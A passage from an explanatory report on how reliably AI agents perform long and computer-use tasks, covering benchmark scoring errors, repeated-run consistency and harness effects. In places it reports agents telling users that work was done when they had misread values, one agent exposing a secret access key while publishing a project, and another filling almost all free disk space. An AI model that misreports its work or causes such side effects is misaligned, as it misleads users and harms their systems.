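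Khanal and colleagues call high variance a sign of capability, but their finding is also less informative than it seems, because variance depends on the average success rate. In the four strongest models, success rates varied about 2.5 times as much across long tasks as across short ones, while in the weakest models they varied less across long tasks. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is its average success rate. This is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p nears 0% or 100%.

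MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones. This formula predicts that such a drop multiplies the variance by 2.4, and the measured factor was 2.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted factor was 0.31 and the measured one was 0.26. The variance therefore adds little to what the averages already show. It also measures differences between tasks, and provides almost no information about whether an agent repeats its successes on the same task.

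### Telling the causes apart

Success rates could fall on longer tasks for several reasons, and *The Horizon Gap* concludes that no theory yet combines them to predict how performance declines. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| More steps | Test each step from a correct starting point, then multiply the success rates |
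| Harder steps | Compare early and late steps of equal difficulty |
| Lost or misleading context | Keep, remove or correct the history |
| Unclear instructions | Supply the correct requirements |
| Exhausted budget | Raise the limit and repeat the run |

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the first of these experiments as a standard check. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, compounding alone would lead it to complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something besides compounding is making the long task harder.

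ChainSWE allows a version of this check. Agents fixed every bug in 20% of chains when each bug started from correct code, and in 17% when they had to build on their own edits. Compounding therefore accounts for nearly all of the failure to complete whole chains. Inherited errors greatly reduce the number of bugs fixed, but mostly after a failed repair, when the chain has already failed. The chains contain only about three bugs on average, so the gap might be larger in longer ones.

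A model can appear to get worse over time when the later steps are simply harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records. At each step the model had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one and report whether it had seen the record before. Errors in recognising repeated records became about six times as common after step 200, while the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps.

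But some later repeats were of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could not occur near the start. Repeats of records seen 5 or 40 steps earlier did not become harder to detect. The model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The other late errors were missed repeats of more distant records and new records that the model wrongly reported as repeats.

Serval also found that adding irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs, although it had never failed without the added text. When Serval changed one of the model's earlier counter values, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder of the correct value before each record returned the model to the correct count within two steps.

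Forgetting may be a smaller problem than using the wrong information. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified the errors agents made in long data analyses and found that errors carried over from earlier steps were more common than failures to recall something. Classifying errors afterwards gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because one error can have several causes. More history can even help. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 planned best midway through a task, while the Gemini 2.5 models did best near the start.

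Failures caused by unclear instructions need a different test. *Take It From Here* (2026) studies agents that take over a software project and must work out the current requirements from its history. In one condition, the researchers supply the correct requirements and keep the starting files, tools, budget and tests the same. An agent that now succeeds had probably misunderstood what to build, while one that still fails probably has trouble building it. The comparison is imperfect because the supplied requirements are also easier to read than a long history.

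Longer tasks are more likely to reach a budget limit, which can by itself lower the success rate. Khanal and colleagues stopped runs after 120,000 input tokens, so the cap may have caused some failures on their longest tasks. Zhao could largely rule out this explanation. At most two of the 800 Qwen3-8B runs in each condition reached the token limit. For gpt-oss-20b, 69 of 800 runs on the longest task gave no usable answer, some because they ran out of tokens. Even if all 69 had got the first 48 steps right, accuracy on those steps would still have been about 23 points lower than in the shorter task.

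More reasoning doesn't always improve decisions whose consequences appear later in a project. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to choose between options at points where the better choice became clear only later. Accuracy fell as the consequences lay further ahead. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models already reasoned longest about the decisions they most often got wrong.

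## How is reliability measured when an agent operates a computer through its screen?

A computer-use agent uses the same windows, menus and buttons as a person. The loop is the same as for a coding agent, except that after each action the harness sends the model a new screenshot instead of a command's output. The model replies with another action, such as a click at specific screen coordinates or a few keystrokes. Some harnesses also send the accessibility tree, a text description of the items on the screen that screen readers for blind people also use.

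Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives an example of a task that needs six actions. The agent starts with a picture open in the image editor GIMP and has to fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer.

A mistyped terminal command usually produces an error message, but a misplaced click often doesn't. The click may select the wrong layer, for example, and the agent finds out only if it notices the difference in the next screenshot.

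Timing causes other errors. If a page loads slowly, the screenshot may still show the old one, so the harness in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, pauses for three seconds after each action. Over a run of 318 actions, the pauses add up to 16 minutes. A click can still land in the wrong place if something moves after the screenshot, and one task tests this with moving pop-ups on a booking page. Websites also change their layouts, and some block automated visitors with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let only people through.

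The strongest models now handle the mechanics of operating a computer through its screen well. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Opus 5.5 lost no points to mistakes in browser actions. Agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually still reported the work as done, so a user who relied on the report would miss the error.

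### OSWorld and its scores

Much of the research on computer-use agents relies on one benchmark, *OSWorld* (2024), which has 369 tasks that agents carry out on a real operating system in a virtual machine. Most evaluations use 361 of them, omitting eight that need Google Drive. After each run, a script written for that task checks only the final state of the machine, such as a saved file or a browser setting. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes them by reporting that they are impossible.

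College students completed 72% of the OSWorld tasks, with a median time of two minutes. The best model at the benchmark's launch in 2024 completed 12%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website. In July 2025 the lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, after fixing more than 300 problems with changed websites, ambiguous instructions and scoring.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, has a top score of 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with a limit of 100 steps and no special access to code or the accessibility tree. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for that result only because the score comes from a single run.

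Both scores are well above the students' 72%, but that doesn't show the agents are better than a practised office worker. Epoch AI suspects that many of the students' slowest attempts involved learning unfamiliar programs, and some of the original tasks were faulty.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI examined every task in OSWorld at a time when the best models scored almost 70%. One author sorted the tasks into the categories below, which can overlap, and a second checked a random sample.

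| Share of tasks | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 15% | The agent needs only a terminal |
| Another 30% | Terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking |
| About 10% | Serious errors make the task invalid |
| About 10% | The task depends on live data from the internet |

Nearly half the tasks are therefore a weak test of whether an agent can use a graphical interface. An agent that scored 86% overall and passed every task in the first two rows would have passed about 75% of the rest. Even an agent without a code tool can use code to avoid the interface. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a spreadsheet library during a run to avoid editing cells by hand. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the top models scored about two points higher with code tools than with the browser, at a half to a third of the cost.

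The errors can make a check too strict or too lenient. One script checks that a car rental starts and ends at noon, although the instruction gives only dates. In another task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. An agent can pass some of the faulty tasks too easily, so they don't cap the score at 90%.

Other instructions are vague. One asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear.

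Changes to the tasks also make scores from different dates hard to compare. XLANG Lab rewrote most instructions in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% by the time of Epoch AI's review. If those changes made impossible tasks solvable, scores would rise even if the models stayed the same.

### Checking the final state, or asking another model

A script that inspects files scores the same files the same way every time, but its author has to anticipate every acceptable result. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 (15.3%) were scored wrongly.

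| Benchmark | What the scorer checks | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Task broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and program settings | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

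Scorers that checked database records made no detected mistakes in 24 runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a true error rate above 10%. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

AssistantBench is the only one of the five that runs entirely on live websites, and it had the most broken tasks. In one run, the agent was looking for a restaurant, but one search engine returned an error and the next required a CAPTCHA. The run counted as a failure, although the agent never had a chance to do the task. Epoch AI describes a similar weakness in an OSWorld task about hotels on TripAdvisor. The script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor reorganises the page.

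As agents improve, scoring errors probably make up a larger share of their recorded failures, because better agents pass more of the sound tasks but are still marked as failing the broken ones. Several points of the gap between 90% and 100% on OSWorld could therefore be scoring errors. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often scorers accept bad work.

Model judges can recognise correct results that a script's author didn't foresee, but they also make errors. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model the same written rules and screenshots, and the two disagreed on 74 of the 150 runs. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes runs where both judges detected a real failure but classified its cause differently. Two groups of people then reviewed every disputed run and 30 of the undisputed ones.

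Judges can also score intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used model judges, checked against human annotations, to decide which ones an agent had met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the difference may come from agents reaching the right result by a route the subgoals don't describe, which a user might not mind.

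### Repeating the same task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether computer-use agents repeat their successes by running the same OSWorld tasks several times. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

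The study then tested three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan. The table gives pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, under three of the conditions.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3, cosmetic changes to the screen | pass^3, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
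| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Randomness in the model explains only part of the inconsistency. The researchers made three smaller models deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. Two of them became more reliable, but the third's pass^3 fell from 22% to 17%. All three still passed some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Since the models no longer varied, the differences presumably began on the screen, perhaps when a window took slightly longer to open.

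The test with cosmetic changes supports this explanation. The changes didn't alter the agent's tasks, yet the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on all three runs fell by about 20. The smaller drop for GPT-5 could be chance. The test also understates the effect, because one of the three runs in the changed condition used the original screen. If that run was typical, Claude's success rate on the altered screens was about four points lower, rather than the 2.7 points the averages show.

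Clearer instructions helped most for GPT-5. The researchers wrote them by consulting the scoring scripts, so they included what the scorer would check as well as what the user wanted. A real user could supply the scorer's criteria only if they knew exactly what result they needed. Still, the 12-point gain suggests that much seemingly erratic behaviour comes from the agent interpreting a vague request differently each time.

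Reusing a plan improved GPT-5's reliability but not Claude's. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after it received a plan based on its own earlier runs and then a refined version. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan and recovered to 66.2% with the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code led to changes that their analysis of the screenshots missed.

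The average score can stay the same despite these reversals. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, ran each of four models twice on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working only from the screen image, scored 52.5% in both runs, but 24 tasks went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass, so it passed about 44% of tasks both times. With a harness that gave it more tools for controlling the browser, the same model averaged 86.7% and passed about 83% of tasks both times.

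The best agents have improved a lot since the tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Claude Fable 5's true success rate on OSWorld-Verified is 86%, its pass^3 must be between 64% and 86%.

### Steps taken and steps needed

Two agents with the same success rate may differ greatly in how many actions they take. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues of the fewest clicks, text entries and keyboard commands that each OSWorld task requires. The median is six, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. Agents average about 30 steps on the same benchmark, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. They seem to take well over the minimum, although the average and the median aren't directly comparable, because a few tasks that need a hundred steps raise the average.

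The count also depends on how a step is defined. On the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 took 190 steps and completed 18.5% of tasks when it looked at the screen after every action. When the harness let it take several actions between screenshots, it took 103 steps but 482 actions, and completed 20.6% of tasks, or about two more tasks.

A limit on steps has little effect on an agent that rarely reaches it. GPT-5.5 completed about 13–14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, probably because it took only 95 steps on average.

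Waiting time may matter more to a user than the number of steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of response times, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on part of OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. OpenAI also reports that tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of website use, take about half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it updated the Codex harness at the same time, so the second gain can't be attributed to the model alone.

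### Hours-long office work

OSWorld's two-minute tasks are too short to represent most office work. OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit a travel expense claim by following a guide, finding the right amounts among messy receipts, matching them to bank charges, and recovering an employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency, which the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

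The tasks run on 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat, so a redesign or CAPTCHA on a real site can't break them. The scorer checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, and the strict score counts only tasks that meet all of them. Scripts do most of the checking, and model judges account for 11.5% of the total score.

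The next table combines results that Steel and Vellum, two software companies, collected from developers and testers.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab and collaborators | June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
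| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release, modified | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, modified | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |

Claude Opus 5's two strict scores differ by eight points, nearly four times the gap between it and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own tests. The ranking of these models is therefore uncertain, but all the strict scores are far below the 98% that the best agents reach on short browser tasks.

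The difference comes mostly from what a long task requires besides clicking. The agents that XLANG Lab and collaborators studied lost track of stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, so most of its failures probably had little to do with finding buttons on the screen.

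Success also fell with length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137–163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, which are mostly software-based. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, since one missed checkpoint out of 27 fails the whole task, but the gap also fits METR's earlier finding that horizons are much shorter for visual computer use.

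The benchmark is good evidence that current agents can do much of an office task lasting an hour or two, and that someone has to check and finish most of the results. It is weaker evidence of how agents handle specific difficulties. Only ten tasks change while the agent is working, and six require it to ask the user a question. The user is simulated and knows a fixed set of facts. No task tests whether an agent can handle a real website that has changed since the previous week.

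An agent can also get a high score while causing damage that the checkpoints don't cover. One agent published a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. XLANG Lab and collaborators check for such side effects in some tasks and report them separately from the score.

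None of the results Steel lists for OSWorld 2.0 includes pass^k, so a company that files expense claims every week can't tell from them whether an agent that gets one claim right would get the next one right.

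## What does a harness do, and how much does it change a score?

Developers design harnesses very differently, so the same model can complete more tasks in one harness than in another. In published comparisons, the difference ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

### The parts of a harness

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses. Claude Code is absent because Anthropic had not published its code. The table shows how much the designs differ.

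| Part | A simple version | An elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Aider: none, because the user chooses the files and the model only writes edits | Moatless Tools: 37 kinds of action |
| Shortening of context | mini-swe-agent: none, so a run that outgrows the window crashes | Gemini CLI: summarises the history, then has the model check the summary for lost information |
| Notes between sessions | SWE-agent: none | Codex CLI: two further models extract and combine notes from past sessions |
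| Planning | mini-swe-agent: the model decides each step as it goes | AutoCodeRover: one stage for finding the relevant code, another for repairing it |
| Retries | mini-swe-agent: a single attempt | Agentless: 20 separate repairs and a majority vote |

Rombaut did not measure performance, so evidence on how much each part of the harness helps has to come from other sources, and there is little evidence for some parts.

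Every harness in the survey that lets the model choose its own actions also lets it read, search, edit and run code. A single command-line tool can do all four, but more specific tools can prevent mistakes. In five of the harnesses, the model edits by quoting the exact text it wants to replace, which Rombaut considers more reliable than referring to line numbers. However, the description of each extra tool takes up space in the prompt, and having more tools gives the model more ways to choose badly. Automation can also waste limited resources. One task in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, and in several runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a script that used up most of them without printing the results.

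Harnesses also differ in how they shorten a long history. OpenCode first replaces old tool outputs with short markers, keeping the most recent 40,000 tokens, and then asks a model for a summary. Cline lets the model decide when to summarise. Prometheus gives each stage of the work a separate history and clears it before a retry. Clearing the history could help on some tasks, since Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely.

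Notes in a file survive when the harness shortens the conversation history. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write instructions to such a file, and the harness loads them in later sessions, including any that are mistaken. Most benchmarks can't measure the benefit of keeping notes between sessions, because each run starts from a fresh copy of the task. A harness with good long-term memory may therefore be more useful at work than its scores suggest.

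Planning in a separate stage can stop an agent from losing track of its goal, but a fixed sequence of stages makes early mistakes hard to correct. AutoCodeRover's repair stage has no search tools, so it can't look for a file that the earlier stage missed.

A harness can also make the agent check its work. Aider runs tests and style checks after each edit and returns any errors to the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This held for all three models in the study, but the testing may not have caused the success, because an agent may be more likely to run a final test when the work is going well. In an experiment that Rombaut cites, instructions that made agents write more or fewer tests changed their success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points, which suggests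 that the effect is small.

Retries can turn several unreliable attempts into one better answer. If the harness could always identify a successful attempt, allowing k attempts would raise an agent's score from its pass@1 to its pass@k. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the harness doesn't have access to the hidden tests. Agentless's majority vote picks the wrong repair if most candidates share a mistake. Retries also work only for actions the harness can undo.

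Some harnesses let the agent start subagents, separate agents that each do part of the work with their own context. A subagent can read dozens of files and return only a short answer, which keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent depends on that answer being right. Codex CLI uses a second model as a safety check. In the version Rombaut studied, it rated the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocked any call rated above 80. This protects the user but could also stop a step the task needs.

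### Harness engineering

Harness engineering is the practice of improving an agent by changing its surroundings instead of the model. Guo and colleagues credit the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and OpenAI with establishing the term in its current sense. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. The engineers directed Codex, which wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have.

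*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, says the product has more than a million lines of code. It describes the ban on hand-written code as a way to force the team to build a harness that could maintain a large application. In this view, a good harness makes explicit some of what experienced developers know and directs human attention to where it matters most.

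The account is evidence that a team can build a large product this way, but not that the harness made the work ten times faster, because the estimate is OpenAI's own and no second team built the same product by hand. The harness in this account also includes the project's own tests and documentation. Benchmarks usually keep those fixed, so the comparisons below measure the effect of a narrower set of changes.

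### One model, several harnesses

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a comparison of harnesses, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each in three harnesses:

- A ReAct loop, with no separate planning stage.
- A planner-actor-rater harness, in which one role breaks down the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews progress.
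- A planner-then-executor harness, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures exclude runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service, and the last column includes them as failures.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faults counted as failures |
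|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest difference is for Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points. A fault that occurred when agents fetched web pages mainly affected the two harnesses with planning, so leaving out the affected runs may remove difficult questions from only those two harnesses' scores.

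The ReAct loop also had an interactive browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect differences in both tools and planning.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true for the easier questions but not for the harder ones, where the harness made the largest difference for the strongest model. Starace also predicted that planning first would help most with questions that include documents. This held in only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty, and in none once Starace left out the faulty runs. However, only 16 questions included documents.

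Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but turned this off to control costs. This may have made the differences larger, because a separate planning stage probably helps a model more when it can't reason first. The same models might depend less on the harness in normal use.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks from 11 actively maintained projects. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three OpenAI models in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

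| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The smallest model in Codex CLI scored higher than the largest one in Terminus-2. The weaker models gained the most from the better harness here, unlike on the harder GAIA questions. The command line did not seem to lower Claude's scores. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored about three points above its reported result.

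Training may explain why OpenAI's models do better in Codex CLI. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, as saying that the company trains its Codex models with the harness present. If it trained the GPT-5.4 models the same way, the Terminus-2 runs tested them outside the harness they were trained with.

Other studies find much smaller differences in success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extension of Terminal-Bench. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens an agent used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved.

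| Harness | Success, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Success, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and even the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The largest difference is 10 points when calculated from the study's breakdown of failures, which lists slightly fewer successes than its table of success rates.

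The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably exaggerated. With Qwen, Goose's figure works out at about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 for each of 18 passes through the loop. A harness that resends the history on every pass would normally use far more, so Goose's total may leave out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because Goose reports a total, but the ratio is unreliable if that total is incomplete. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which count tokens the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Dan and colleagues report similar results. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

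Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied how price relates to performance, using results for 18 models from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They compared the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python, with other harnesses, most of them built for a single benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching harnesses gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls tenfold a year, so switching harnesses can lower the price as much as about two years of progress.

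The benefit of a harness depended on the model and the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, a harness that lets the model debug its own code made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a specialised harness helped some models and made others worse or more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that everything in their analysis is relative to one baseline harness, and that the specialised harnesses may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the costs also leave out caching discounts, which providers give for text they have recently processed, so harnesses that resend a lot of history look more expensive than they are.

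### Why the estimates disagree

A better harness can't add much to a score already close to 100%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three models in three harnesses on the revised version.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

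GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had almost no room to improve. Inkling had more, and its scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 points. In Starace's results for Opus 4.7, the gap between harnesses was also larger on harder questions, at up to 28 points compared with 3 on easier ones.

The size of the difference also depends on how poor the weakest harness is. Vats and Golev compared three finished products that can all edit files and run commands, whereas the largest differences usually involve a harness that lacks a useful tool or works badly with the model. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nine general agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77. The paper calls this a limited difference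 because planning and tool use varied even more, but it is larger than any gap in Starace's study. Some of the difference could come from how well the researchers connected each framework to the benchmarks.

Even a small incompatibility between a harness and the scorer can lower a score. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, Pi and OpenCode caused 13 failures by making the agent use a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the scorer used.

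How much a harness changes a score also depends on the kind of task. A command line gives an agent access to almost everything it needs to repair code, so harnesses have less to add. For web research, an agent needs tools to search for pages and read them, and a harness with poor tools limits even a strong model.

Sample size affects how large a difference appears. On 50 tasks, one task is worth two percentage points. Three equally good harnesses will rarely get identical scores, so the gap between the best and the worst is usually above zero by chance. Budgets also differ between studies. Vats and Golev stopped runs after 15 minutes and Dan and colleagues after 50 minutes, so a slow but effective harness could do worse in the first study. METR gave Claude Code and Codex the same token budgets as its simpler harnesses, and acknowledges that Claude Code and Codex may have needed more.

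The best harness depends on the model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), two of four models did best on average in Codex CLI and the other two in OpenCode. The harness can also change which model ranks first. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) tested 12 models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 37.8% in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline with 31.2%.

### Do elaborate harnesses do better?

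Results for mini-swe-agent suggest that elaborate harnesses are not generally better than simple ones. Its developers describe it as a 100-line agent, and it gives the model a single command-line tool. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, it came within two points of the best harness for all three models, even though it stopped any command that ran for more than 30 seconds.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares the score differences between harnesses with the variation between repeated runs in the same harness. On 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 in three rounds with Claude Code. It passed 37 with mini-swe-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of 391 tasks, it passed 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.1% with mini-swe-agent and 93.4% with OpenCode. For this model, switching from a minimal harness to an elaborate one changed the score by about two percentage points at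 most.

However, *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work other than fixing reported bugs, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in their developers' own harnesses than in mini-swe-agent. The models also searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness.

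An elaborate harness therefore seems most useful when it supplies a tool the task needs, or when the developer has trained the model to use that harness. It adds little when a strong model repairs code from a command line. Guo and colleagues write that developers increasingly train models to plan, check their work and recover from errors, which may be why harnesses no longer need to enforce these behaviors.

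A harness could also affect whether an agent repeats its successes, but there is little evidence on this. *scBench-Long* (2026) ran models three times on 21 long biology tasks. In both Claude Code and Pi, Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight tasks at least once and two tasks all three times. It solved six tasks at least twice in Claude Code, compared with three in Pi. These numbers are too small to tell whether Claude Code makes the model more reliable.

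### Can models improve harnesses themselves?

Harnesses are software, so a model that writes code can also rewrite a harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models do this. Each model started with the same minimal harness, which had one tool for running commands and one for submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the tasks in the harness, while the model under test read the results and edited the harness code. The model under test had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the scores on 160 practice tasks. *Evo-Bench* then tested the final harness on 448 new tasks.

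| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Made by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

With its 16.6-point gain, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched the human-made harnesses, which were built separately for each kind of work. But about 13 of those points came from search. The starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol added both. On general tasks, it beat the human-made harness by two tasks out of 64, and Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

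The gains also overstate what the same work would achieve on ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks, then favoured the tasks on which better harnesses scored higher. This is a sensible way to compare models as harness engineers, but it leaves out tasks on which the harness makes little difference.

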